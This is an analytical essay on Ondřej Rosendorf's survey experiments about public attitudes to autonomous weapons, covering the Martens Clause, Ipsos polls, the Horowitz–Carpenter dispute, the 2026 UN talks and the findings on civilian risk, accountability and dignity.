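# Ondřej Rosendorf's survey experiments on public attitudes to killer robots

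## Autonomous weapons and the appeal to public conscience

Ondřej Rosendorf is a Czech political scientist who studies what citizens and governments think about autonomous weapons, which critics call "killer robots". Once someone activates them, these weapons select and attack targets without further human input. Campaigners for a treaty against these weapons argue that the public finds them morally unacceptable, and that the laws of war give this rejection some legal weight. Rosendorf has tested how firm the rejection is and the reasons for it, mostly with Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka of Charles University in Prague.

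Rosendorf first studied the diplomacy of autonomous weapons. In his master's thesis at Charles University, *Campaign to stop 'killer robots'* (2018), he tried to predict the outcome of the international talks on a pre-emptive ban. He estimated each state's preferences from a content analysis of the discussions, then applied the median voter theorem, which holds that majority voting tends to settle on the position of the voter in the middle. He predicted a moderately binding form of regulation, such as a framework convention or a moratorium. He received his doctorate in international relations from the same university in March 2024. He works on arms control and emerging technologies at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy (IFSH) in Hamburg, according to its staff profile *Dr. Ondřej Rosendorf*. He is also a postdoctoral researcher at the Peace Research Center Prague, whose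 profile *Ondřej Rosendorf* lists several experiments with Smetana and Vranka on attitudes to nuclear and chemical weapons, which use the same method as the studies of killer robots.

### What a survey experiment adds to a poll

Most of the experiments compare an autonomous weapon with an armed, remote-controlled drone. A distant pilot chooses the drone's target in each attack, while the autonomous weapon selects its own targets once a person has activated it. Both keep the attacker's crew out of danger, so the comparison isolates how targets are chosen.

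An ordinary poll can measure what share of people oppose autonomous weapons, but not what their opposition depends on. If 60 percent are against, some of them may expect the weapons to hit the wrong people and others may believe that no machine should ever kill, but the total does not show how many hold each view. The pollster can ask for reasons, though people do not always know what moves them. In a survey experiment, the researcher writes two or more versions of a text and assigns respondents to them at random. One group might read that the weapon makes fewer mistakes than a human pilot, and another that it makes just as many. Because the assignment is random, the groups are similar on average, and any sizeable difference in their answers comes from the difference in the text. However, respondents are reacting to a scenario that the researcher has written, and it may not resemble any weapon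 that an army could buy.

### From the Martens Clause to a ban

The legal argument rests on the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Great and lesser powers there could not agree on how much authority an occupying army should have over the local population, so the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed a compromise for cases that the new treaty left open. Under the clause's modern version, in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, international law still protects both civilians and soldiers in cases that no treaty covers. This protection comes from custom and from two moral sources, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

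Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, used the Martens Clause to argue for a ban on autonomous weapons in a 2018 report with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Existing treaties require every weapon to allow its user to distinguish civilians from combatants and keep civilian harm proportionate, but none has specific rules for machines that choose their own targets. The report argues that the Martens Clause therefore applies, and that the weapons have to meet its two moral standards.

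Human Rights Watch's argument from humanity is that a machine lacks compassion and the legal and ethical judgment to keep killing to a minimum. Even a machine that hit only lawful targets would fail, on this view, because it could not understand the value of the life it was taking and would reduce its victim to an object. The organisation cites strong opposition from both the public and governments as evidence of public conscience. It rejects regulation as insufficient because rules confining the weapons to certain places, for instance, would neither stop them from spreading to less scrupulous users nor protect the dignity of the people killed. It therefore calls for a ban on development, production and use. One precedent is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed before the weapons had come into use and after a debate full of appeals to conscience.

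The weakest link is probably the evidence from governments. By July 2018, 26 states supported a pre-emptive ban, while more than 100 had called for some legally binding instrument. Human Rights Watch closes the distance between the two figures by treating the demand for meaningful human control as "effectively equivalent to a ban" on weapons without it. But a state can want binding rules on human control and still expect to keep some autonomous weapons, depending on how the rules define control. (Rosendorf's 2021 study examined which governments back a ban.)

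Lawyers also disagree about what the clause does. On a narrow reading, it only reminds states that customary law still applies and that an act is not permitted just because a treaty doesn't mention it. Human Rights Watch objects that this would make the words about humanity and conscience redundant. Others treat humanity and conscience as independent sources of law, so that a weapon that offends against either is unlawful for that reason alone. The jurist Antonio Cassese took an intermediate position, that courts and states should interpret the law in line with humanity and public conscience where it is in doubt. In 2018 the International Committee of the Red Cross left open whether the clause is a binding yardstick or an ethical guideline. The dispute affects how opinion data can be used, because on the narrow reading no poll could make a weapon illegal. As a fallback, Human Rights Watch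 argues that states must at least take conscience into account when they judge a new weapon and consider new law.

### The polls

In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed 1,000 Americans through the polling firm YouGov to check whether they were as hostile to autonomous weapons as campaigners had said. Asked how they felt about the trend towards using fully autonomous weapons, 55 percent were opposed, 26 percent were in favour and 18 percent were not sure. Fifty-three percent supported the campaign for a ban. Opposition reached 73 percent among active-duty military personnel, a figure Human Rights Watch has emphasised, although a sample of 1,000 Americans can contain only a handful of them.

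Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers in their own words. Supporters most often wrote about protecting American troops. Opponents tended to cite moral principles, and some feared machines running out of control. Many of the undecided leaned towards caution.

The international figures come from the market research company Ipsos, which ran three online surveys for the campaign.

| Ipsos survey | Countries | Opposed | In support | Not sure |
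|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 23 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| December 2018 | 26 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| December 2020 | 28 | 62% | 21% | 17% |

Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use* (2019) gives the wording of the 2018 question. Respondents first read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of lethal autonomous weapons systems. They then read that these systems would select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike present-day drones, whose targets humans select and attack. They were then asked how they felt about the use of "such lethal autonomous weapons systems in war". The definition is fair and correctly distinguishes the weapons from drones, but the opening suggests that something about them is legally and morally doubtful, and respondents learn nothing about how accurate the weapons would be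 or whom they might spare.

Opinion varied widely by country. In 2018, 72 percent of German respondents were opposed, compared with 60 percent of Chinese, 52 percent of American and 46 percent of Brazilian respondents. In India, 50 percent were in favor and 37 percent were opposed. Ipsos warned that in ten of the countries, including China, Brazil and India, its online panel represented a more affluent and connected population rather than the whole nation.

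The campaign presented the rise from 56 to 61 percent as a hardening of public sentiment, but that claim is hard to sustain because Ipsos had added three countries and, as Human Rights Watch noted, slightly revised the question. In under two years, opposition rose by 24 percentage points in China and fell by 10 in Russia. Whatever their cause, such swings do not look like settled conviction. The overall result was steadier between 2018 and 2020, when Ipsos used an identical survey, according to Human Rights Watch.

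In 2018 and 2020 Ipsos gave opponents of autonomous weapons a list of possible concerns, from which they could pick several. Both times, 66 percent chose the statement that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill". Over half thought the weapons would be unaccountable (54 percent, then 53), and many worried about technical failures (45 percent, then 42). In 2018, 21 percent thought they would be illegal and 10 percent too expensive. The answer about the moral line matters most for the argument from conscience, because better engineering could reduce technical failures but could not make a machine human. However, a ready-made statement is easy to tick. Someone who ticks it may hold a principle that would survive any improvement in the technology, or may only feel a vaguer unease that the statement expresses well.

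Human Rights Watch concedes in its 2018 report that polls alone "are not sufficient measures of the public conscience", because question wording can influence the answers and people may answer without much moral thought. It gives more weight to the views of experts who have considered the matter at length.

### Horowitz's experiment and the dispute with Carpenter

In 2016 Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, published an experiment on how much the wording of the question matters. In one group of Americans, who answered a question much like Carpenter's with no further context, 48 percent opposed autonomous weapons and 38 percent supported them. Carpenter had also found more opposition than support, but by a larger margin. Other groups read that the weapons would protect American troops, that they were more effective than the alternatives, or that they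 were not more effective. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that "public opposition to autonomous weapons is contextual", and that it was too early to say that the weapons violate the Martens Clause because the public opposes them.

Carpenter accepted Horowitz's data but rejected his inference. She argued that anyone can change survey answers by building favourable assumptions into a question, and that Horowitz had given people reasons to like the weapons but not the reasons to fear them that her own respondents had raised, such as civilian deaths and malfunctions. Her deeper objection was that the law of war, which weighs military necessity against humanitarian concern, appeals to conscience to find out what people think is right rather than what they think is useful. She compared the design to asking about torture after telling people that a bomb is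 about to go off and that torture works. In a comment on Horowitz's reply, she wrote that he had asked people to "turn their consciences off long enough to answer your survey questions".

Horowitz answered that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had wanted to know whether context shapes attitudes, and had chosen favourable descriptions because Carpenter had already shown that people start out opposed. If opposition had persisted under those conditions, it would have been especially strong evidence for her side. He also doubted that any question is free of framing. A person who dislikes all weapons will say no to autonomous ones, and in a simple poll that answer will be counted as opposition to autonomy. Most Americans have also thought little about the subject. If governments ever make a serious public case for autonomous weapons, people will form their views while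 hearing it, and a poll taken beforehand may not predict those views well.

On the narrow legal point, Carpenter seems to me to have the stronger argument if the added information is about the safety of one's own troops. People can have a moral objection to a weapon and still set it aside for an advantage. But her argument is much weaker when the information concerns civilians, because someone who comes to accept an autonomous weapon on learning that it would kill fewer bystanders may well be following their conscience. Carpenter regarded the protection of civilians as a moral argument for the weapons, though few of her respondents had made it. Horowitz's experiment could not settle how people would respond to such information. He suggested that later researchers test moral and humanitarian arguments on both sides, compare autonomous weapons with other weapons, and survey people outside the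 United States. Rosendorf and his colleagues have since done much of this, including an experiment in which they varied the risk to civilians.

### Where the UN talks stand

While scholars argued over how to measure conscience, diplomats had been discussing the weapons since 2013, chiefly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The CCW works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. The weapons' critics do far better in the General Assembly, which decides by majority vote but whose resolutions are not binding. The Assembly adopted its third annual resolution on the subject on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to its record of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for this year's resolution in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament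 committee, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

The CCW's own talks reached a decision point three weeks later, at its Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. In September, 128 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. AFP called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru then proposed that states negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. When the conference opened on 16 November, Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal.

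Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the two countries weakened the draft text during the week. For a time on Friday the draft referred to a "framework protocol", similar to the framework convention that Rosendorf had forecast in 2018. By half past three on Saturday morning, after Russian objections, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the words "prohibitions and restrictions". States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. Rosendorf's median-voter forecast assumed, in effect, that a position in the middle of the range would prevail, but under consensus the least willing state limits what can be agreed.

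The polls had little visible influence on this. Ipsos found majorities against autonomous weapons in the two countries that resisted hardest, Russia (59 percent) and the United States (52 percent). Part of the reason may be that, as Horowitz remarked, the weapons are not a hot-button issue for Americans, since a government risks little by ignoring a view that few voters hold strongly.

States that want binding rules could now leave the CCW and write a treaty among themselves, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that these states are increasingly prepared to do so, but that much depends on the outcome of the next two years of talks. Such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, and Russia and the United States would very likely stay out.

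## The 2021 and 2022 studies: which governments back a ban, and whom citizens blame

### Which governments back a ban

By January 2019, long before the conference of November 2026, Russia, the United States, Israel and South Korea had said they would not support negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons, while 28 countries were calling for a ban (Human Rights Watch 2019). Namibia joined them that October, bringing the number to 30, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Rosendorf looked for what these supporters had in common in *Predictors of support for a ban on killer robots* (2021), published in *Contemporary Security Policy*. The article is about the positions of states, not the opinions of their citizens.

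A government can respond to an emerging weapon by trying to acquire it or by trying to get every country to give it up in advance, which Rosendorf calls preventive arms control. His theory is that governments prefer a ban when they lack the capacity or the incentive to develop the weapon. A country without an advanced arms industry gives up very little by supporting a ban on autonomous weapons, and if the ban succeeds, its richer rivals lose an advantage it could never have matched. For a country that already leads in military robotics, the same treaty would mean abandoning years of investment.

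Rosendorf tested the theory using data on many countries' positions at a single point in time. Consistent with the theory, countries with greater financial and technological capacities were less likely to support a ban. Democracies and autocracies were both less likely to support one than mixed regimes, which combine features of the two. Support was more likely among states with a strong humanitarian orientation and among those with high "socialization" in particular arms control regimes, which means roughly that taking part in such agreements has accustomed a government to their norms.

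Capacity alone does not explain the result for political regimes. Democracies and autocracies may both gain from replacing soldiers with machines, though for different reasons. Elected governments suffer politically when their own troops die, and autocrats may want a force that cannot mutiny. But mixed regimes might face some of both pressures, so this explanation is speculative.

Data from a single point in time can show that richer states are less likely to support a ban, but not why. Poorer states may support one because they could not compete, as Rosendorf suggests. They may also expect others to use the weapons on their territory, or they may follow the line of their regional allies, and any of these motives would produce much the same pattern. The arms control finding is also ambiguous. Years of treaty meetings might make a government more favourable to bans, or governments that already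 favoured bans might have joined more treaties. Distinguishing between these explanations would require following countries over time to see whether their positions changed after their capacities or memberships did. Only about 30 of nearly 200 states supported a ban, so a few changed positions could also alter the estimates.

Even so, the results weaken the case for treating governments' positions as evidence of public conscience, as Human Rights Watch had done. If a state's support for a ban falls as it becomes more able to build the weapons, some of that support probably comes from self-interest. Some also seems to come from principle, since support is linked to humanitarian orientation. Governments also don't simply follow their publics. Brazil joined Austria and Chile in formally proposing negotiations on a binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control, according to Stop Killer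 Robots, although fewer than half of the Brazilians Ipsos surveyed had opposed the weapons.

Rosendorf concluded that it would be "exceedingly difficult" to bring in the most relevant countries, which he named as Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States, if campaigners continued to insist on prohibition. The quotation comes from a passage that a reader posted online, as recorded by Altmetric, a service that tracks mentions of research. The states most willing to sign a ban tend to be those with the least to give up, so a treaty among them would restrain few of the weapons' likely users. Rosendorf's wording leaves open the possibility that a weaker agreement might attract the four countries, though Russia and the United States resisted even that in November 2026.

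### The responsibility gap

While studying governments, Rosendorf was also working with Smetana and Vranka on an experiment about whom citizens blame when an autonomous weapon kills civilians. Many opponents of the weapons in the Ipsos polls had worried about accountability. Philosophers had developed that worry into an argument about what they call a responsibility gap.

The name comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about learning machines in general. Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and were free to choose between alternatives. Ordinary machines and tools fit this principle well. Someone who burns their house down with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.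 Sometimes no one is at fault. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a Mars vehicle by radio while signals take 20 minutes to arrive and a sandstorm blocks the view. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody would hold the technician responsible, and society bears the loss.

Matthias then supposes that the vehicle steers itself and learns from experience which kinds of terrain are easy to cross. It falls into a hole again. The technician gave no command that led it there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle was acting on what it had learned on Mars. If the software is a neural network, no one can inspect it to find out what it has learned. If it learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable. As such machines spread, Matthias argues, they will cause more and more harm for which no one can justly be held responsible, because no one had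 enough control over it. He does not think society could realistically stop using them.

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about war but reached a stricter conclusion. He imagined an aircraft, controlled by sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it may have aimed to frighten other soldiers watching. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges. Sparrow asked whether a court should instead try the programmers, the officer who ordered the aircraft's use or the machine itself, and rejected all three options. The more the machine acts for its own reasons, he argued, the less fair it is to hold anyone else responsible. Yet even a very intelligent machine would probably not be a full moral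 agent, because it is hard to see how anyone could hold it responsible either.

Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be unethical, since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argued that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also made the practical argument that courts could not prosecute war crimes if they could not identify the culprits. He accepted that accidents happen in every war, and objected only to weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible. Requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expected faster combat to lead armies to drop the requirement.

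Both arguments depend on the machine being unpredictable, but some autonomous weapons are predictable. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, give the example of the Israeli Harpy, which searches for enemy radar signals after launch and dives into their source. It counts as an autonomous weapon, but the people who launch it know what kind of target it will attack. Sparrow himself accepted that "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons.

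Marcus Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replied to Sparrow that armies already divide responsibility among many people. Civilian leaders and officers limit what soldiers may do and are accountable for how they do so. An autonomous weapon would operate within the same hierarchy, so its creators and its military and civilian superiors would be responsible for its actions to the extent that they had failed to do what was necessary to prevent harm. According to Rosendorf and colleagues, the lawyer Michael Schmitt took a similar view of programmers and commanders who disregard the laws of war. Other critics doubt Sparrow's premise that a war can be just only if someone is accountable for the deaths in it.

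The hardest cases arise when everyone in the chain of command took proper care. If a well-trained and well-supervised soldier shoots prisoners anyway, the soldier is guilty and the commander may not be. If a machine does the same, no one bears the soldier's share of the guilt. Someone who agrees with Schulzke can answer that an officer who sends an unpredictable machine to a place where enemies may surrender has not taken proper care. This is persuasive if the machine is known to be erratic, but less so if it behaved well through years of testing. A state could close the legal gap by making commanders liable whether or not they were at fault, but this would not satisfy those who think it unjust to punish people for what they could neither foresee nor control.

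### Whom Americans blamed

In *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (*Peace and Conflict*, 2022), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka presented ordinary Americans with scenarios of a military strike that killed civilians, varying how autonomous the weapon was. They measured whether participants approved of the strike, how ethical they thought it was, and how much they blamed the commanders and operators for the deaths. The three had already reported the results in *Autonomous Weapons and Moral Judgements* (2019), so participants answered before chatbots had made capable AI familiar to most people.

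As the weapon's autonomy increased, people approved of the strike less and judged it less ethical. Their blame for commanders and operators did not change.

The strikes all harmed civilians but differed in how autonomous the weapon was. A general dislike of military strikes would lower approval of all of them, so it does not explain the fall in approval. But the fall does not show whether people objected to autonomy on principle or expected the machine to make more mistakes. Rosendorf and his colleagues tried to separate these reasons in their 2023 experiment by telling some respondents how accurate each weapon was.

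Participants did not blame the humans less when the humans gave up control over the choice of target, as they would have if they had reasoned like Matthias and Sparrow. The three researchers concluded that ordinary citizens still regard people as the ultimate "moral agents". But the reasons for the blame may differ even if the amount is the same. People might blame a drone pilot for picking the wrong target, and blame whoever activated an autonomous weapon for relying on it at all. That would be close to Schulzke's view that the fault lies in failing to prevent harm.

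The finding is also tentative, because a survey can easily miss a small change in blame. Other experiments with Americans have found that people blame an operator less as a weapon becomes more autonomous, so the result may depend on the scenario or the wording of the question. Meier, Wylie and Laham offer a possible reason for the disagreement in *Who's to Blame?*. Their three studies, with 628 participants in total, described people and machines in settings that included automated driving, medicine and military decision-making. Participants blamed an agent more if it had broken a norm, and this effect did not differ between machines and humans. In the last study, more blame for one agent went with less blame for the other. People might therefore blame a commander less when the machine clearly misbehaves, but not when it does what it was sent to do.

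These results don't settle whether the blame is fair. Sparrow's argument is about whether anyone can *justly* be responsible, and people sometimes blame whoever is nearest for things no one could have prevented, so even an operator whom every American blamed might be a scapegoat. The experiment bears more directly on Matthias's argument that the usual ways of assigning responsibility clash with "our sense of justice" when machines learn. If people still blame commanders just as much, the clash may be weaker than he supposed. He could reply that people reading a brief scenario may not consider what the commander could have foreseen.

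The result suggests that letting a machine choose targets would not reliably protect officers from public anger when civilians die. Participants blamed the humans just as much for the more autonomous strikes but approved of those strikes less, which suggests that having someone to blame is not enough to make the weapons acceptable. Rosendorf and his colleagues later tested this more directly by telling some respondents beforehand that military officers would be accountable for unlawful deaths.

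## The 2023 experiment: how the risk of hitting civilians changes Americans' choice

To find out whether Americans object to autonomy itself or expect machines to make more mistakes, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka told some respondents how likely each weapon was to mistake civilians for targets, and then asked everyone which weapon a commander should use. The journal *Security Studies* published the results in 2023 as *Algorithmic Aversion?*

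### Objections that better technology could remove

A contingent objection, such as the complaint that autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters, depends on the limits of present technology. A non-contingent objection would remain even if the technology improved. One example is the belief that no machine should decide to kill. If the public's opposition is mostly contingent, it could fade as the weapons improve, and a treaty that relied on it could lose public support.

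Rosendorf and his colleagues tested three hypotheses. They expected support for autonomous weapons to rise if the weapons were less likely than human-operated ones to misidentify civilians as targets. They also expected it to rise if people knew that military officers would be accountable for the strike. They expected people who were more concerned about human dignity to support the weapons less. The worry about misidentification is contingent, unlike the worry about dignity. The worry about accountability is contingent for people who would be content with a law that made someone liable, but not for people who share Sparrow's objection of principle.

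People have some reason to expect autonomous weapons to make mistakes. The Patriot missile defence system has several times misidentified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles, and an algorithm can repeat an error for a long time because it lacks the awareness to notice that something is wrong. A future weapon might still do better than a soldier, because it would not need to protect itself when unsure what it was looking at, could carry more sensors, and would not feel fear or anger.

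Even then, people might not trust it. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to prefer human judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm performs better. Patients, for example, prefer a doctor's advice partly because they think an algorithm cannot take account of what is unusual about them. People also forgive human errors more readily than machine errors. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgment in a variety of estimation and forecasting tasks. Moral decisions seem to be different. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, found in a series of studies that people did not want machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine or the military, even when the decisions turned out well. This was partly because they thought machines lacked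 a complete mind.

Choosing a target involves both recognition and moral judgment. Telling a farmer from an insurgent is a recognition task, and people who see targeting that way should accept a machine that does it better. Deciding whether to kill the insurgent is a moral choice, and greater accuracy should reassure people less if they focus on that choice.

### A strike on a training camp

The researchers recruited 999 American adults through Prolific, an online survey platform, between 7 and 9 June 2022. Prolific tends to attract more men than women, and people who are younger, more liberal and more educated than average, so the researchers set quotas for gender and party. The sample was still more educated than the population, with 63 percent holding a university degree compared with 48 percent.

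Respondents read that their country had joined a UN-mandated force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. The force had received intelligence about a suspected training camp in a nearby village, and its commander was deciding whether to send a remote-controlled armed drone or an autonomous one. Either might kill civilians misidentified as targets.

The researchers then assigned respondents at random to one of five versions of the text. The control group read nothing more. The other four groups read what data from previous operations showed about the risk of misidentification:

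- In the "equal risk" version, both drones carried the same risk.
- The "equal risk + responsibility" version added that officers in the chain of command had a duty to minimise the risk and would be accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians.
- In the "unequal risk" version, the risk was modestly higher for the remote-controlled drone.
- In the "highly unequal risk" version, it was much higher for the remote-controlled drone.

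They kept the risk figures fairly low because a strike very likely to kill civilians might have seemed indiscriminate whichever drone carried it out. As a rough guide, they used the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's data on American drone strikes, in which about one in eight of the people killed was a civilian.

Respondents then chose which of the two drones the commander should use. Those who first answered "neither" had to pick one in a follow-up question. Because both drones were armed, a general dislike of weapons cannot explain the choice, but respondents could not refuse to strike in their final answer.

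### What the risk figures changed

Only 7 percent of the control group chose the autonomous drone. For the other groups, *Algorithmic Aversion?* gives odds ratios. The counts and percentages below are calculated from those ratios and the group sizes.

| Version of the text | Respondents | Chose the autonomous drone | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 216 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Equal risk | 202 | 28 | 13.9% |
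| Equal risk + responsibility | 189 | 31 | 16.4% |
| Unequal risk | 188 | 117 | 62.2% |
| Highly unequal risk | 204 | 137 | 67.2% |

The odds of an answer are the number of people who gave it divided by the number who did not. In the control group, 16 people chose the autonomous drone and 200 did not, so the odds were 0.08. In the equal-risk group, 28 did and 174 did not, so the odds were about 0.16. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the published odds ratio of 2.011. An odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio between the shares of people who gave the answer. Between the equal-risk and unequal-risk groups, the odds ratio was 10.24, but the share choosing the autonomous drone rose from about 14 to 62 percent, making it roughly four and a half times as large.

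That is still a very large effect for a modest difference in risk, and it held up in the researchers' further checks. Making the autonomous drone much safer, rather than slightly safer, added only about five percentage points (odds ratio 1.241), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.308). Most people who were willing to switch apparently did so as soon as the autonomous drone had any advantage. A third of the highly unequal group still chose the human pilot, despite reading that this put civilians at much greater risk. Some of them may have objected to the autonomous drone regardless of the risk to civilians, and others may not have believed the figures.

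The difference between the control and equal-risk groups is much less certain. Support for the autonomous drone doubled when people read that the risks were the same, and Rosendorf and his colleagues suggest this is because some people assume it is riskier unless told otherwise. But only 28 people in the equal-risk group chose the autonomous drone, and about 15 would have done so at the control group's rate, so the finding depends on some 13 respondents. It also did not hold when the researchers excluded people who failed a question about the risk figures, or when they weighted the sample to resemble the American population.

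There is better evidence that Americans assume the autonomous drone is riskier. The researchers showed the control version to a separate sample of 300 Americans and asked them to estimate each drone's risk of hitting civilians. The average estimate was around 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the remote-controlled one. People who thought the autonomous drone was less risky were more likely to choose it, but those who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the remote-controlled one.

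The article describes this last analysis inconsistently. It defines the difference in risk as the autonomous drone's estimated risk minus the remote-controlled drone's, and reports that higher values went with more support for the autonomous drone (odds ratio 1.036). Taken literally, this means that people favoured the autonomous drone more the more dangerous they thought it was. The authors interpret the result the other way round, which makes far more sense, and they probably subtracted in the opposite order. If so, and if the measure is in percentage points, a ten-point shift in the autonomous drone's favour raised the odds of choosing it by about 40 percent.

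These estimates alone cannot show that beliefs about risk cause the aversion, because someone who already dislikes the idea of a killer robot may guess a high figure for that reason. The main experiment avoids this problem by assigning the risk figures at random. In their written explanations, most people in the control group who preferred the remote-controlled drone also expressed some worry about accidents. One did not believe that AI was "advanced enough to properly distinguish between targets yet", an objection that better technology could remove.

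### Accountability

Telling people that officers would be accountable made little difference. About 16 percent of the group that read this chose the autonomous drone, compared with 14 percent of those who read only that the risks were equal. The odds ratio was 1.219 (p = 0.484), so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. So few people in either group chose the autonomous drone that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and the counts are compatible with an odds ratio from about 0.7 to 2.1. However, the researchers repeated the comparison in a larger survey of 1,037 Americans and again found no effect.

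In that larger survey, 57 percent of respondents thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone than for deaths caused by a remote-controlled one, and 55 percent thought the same about moral responsibility. Yet people who held these views were no more likely than others to prefer the human pilot. In the main experiment, only 8 of the 216 people in the control group mentioned accountability when explaining their choice.

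One reason for caution is that reading about accountable officers did not change how hard people thought it would be to hold someone to account. If the statement did not reassure them, the experiment could not test the effect of reassurance. The statement also applied to the strike as a whole, so it gave people no reason to prefer one drone to the other. A more specific promise, such as a law making the commander liable for whatever an autonomous drone did, might have had more effect. People's beliefs about accountability also did not predict their choices. This finding does not depend on the statement, so it is stronger evidence that the responsibility gap matters less to the public than to philosophers.

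The 57 percent figure is compatible with the 2022 study, in which people blamed commanders and operators just as much when the weapon was more autonomous. Someone can think that a commander deserves blame and still expect that a court won't hold the commander responsible.

### Dignity

Human Rights Watch's objection that a machine reduces its victim to an object is a form of the argument from dignity. Christof Heyns, who was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that death by algorithm treats people as data points rather than as complete and unique human beings. The victim of an autonomous weapon cannot appeal to a soldier who might decide at the last moment not to shoot.

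Critics reply that it may make no difference to the victim whether a human or a machine kills them, and that human soldiers often fall short of the standard anyway. Some find the idea of dignity too vague to settle anything. Others accept that automated killing is undignified but think that sparing more civilians would outweigh this. There is a little evidence about the victim's point of view. In a 2015 poll by the Open Roboethics Institute, cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), 60 percent of respondents said they would rather be attacked by a remotely operated weapon than by an autonomous one. They may have been thinking of their dignity or of their chances of survival.

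Rosendorf and his colleagues could not vary dignity as they varied risk, because on this argument any autonomous weapon violates it. Instead, they went back to their 999 respondents a month later, reached 836 of them, and measured how much each person cared about dignity. Respondents rated their agreement with the statements that "even terrorists should be treated with dignity" and that "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". They also read about a proposal to execute prisoners with an autonomous machine, and said whether it would violate the prisoners' dignity more seriously. Each person's score was the average of the three answers, on a scale from 1 to 6.

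People with higher scores were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, as the researchers had expected, but the link was no longer statistically significant when they weighted the sample to match the population. The link is also hard to interpret, because the score may measure a general moral objection to autonomous weapons more than a concern for dignity. The statement that only humans should kill humans does not mention dignity and comes close to saying that the weapons are wrong, so people who agree with it will tend to choose the human pilot.

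In the two groups that read that the remote-controlled drone was riskier for civilians, people's scores for concern about undignified killing, whatever those scores measure, had no significant relationship with their choices. The researchers conclude that many people will set this concern aside if the human pilot is even modestly more likely to hit civilians.

The survey of 1,037 people asked about dignity more directly. Seventy-one percent saw no difference in dignity between the two drones, but 41 percent thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a human pilot to. Those who thought it less ethical were more likely to prefer the remote-controlled drone, while those who thought it more undignified were not. None of the written answers in the main experiment used the word "dignity" or referred to treating people as objects, but some objected on moral grounds in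 plainer terms. One respondent wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands", and another that "humans have compassion, computers don't".

People may, however, be moved by a principle they can't name. Horowitz pointed out in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that moral attitudes are often unconscious and therefore hard to put into words. The choice of enemy may also have affected the answers. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, published by the research centre Perry World House, describes dehumanisation as both a cause and an effect of public support for new military technologies. Respondents who already regard members of Boko Haram as less than human will see little violation of dignity in a machine killing them.

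### Would the public support more accurate weapons?

The researchers draw the strong conclusion that if autonomous weapons prove better than human-operated ones at telling civilians from targets, "the public will support them", and regulation may therefore be unsustainable in the long run. The jump from 14 to 62 percent is good evidence that accuracy matters a great deal to Americans. Carpenter's objection applies less to this result than to Horowitz's, because the greater accuracy benefited civilians rather than troops.

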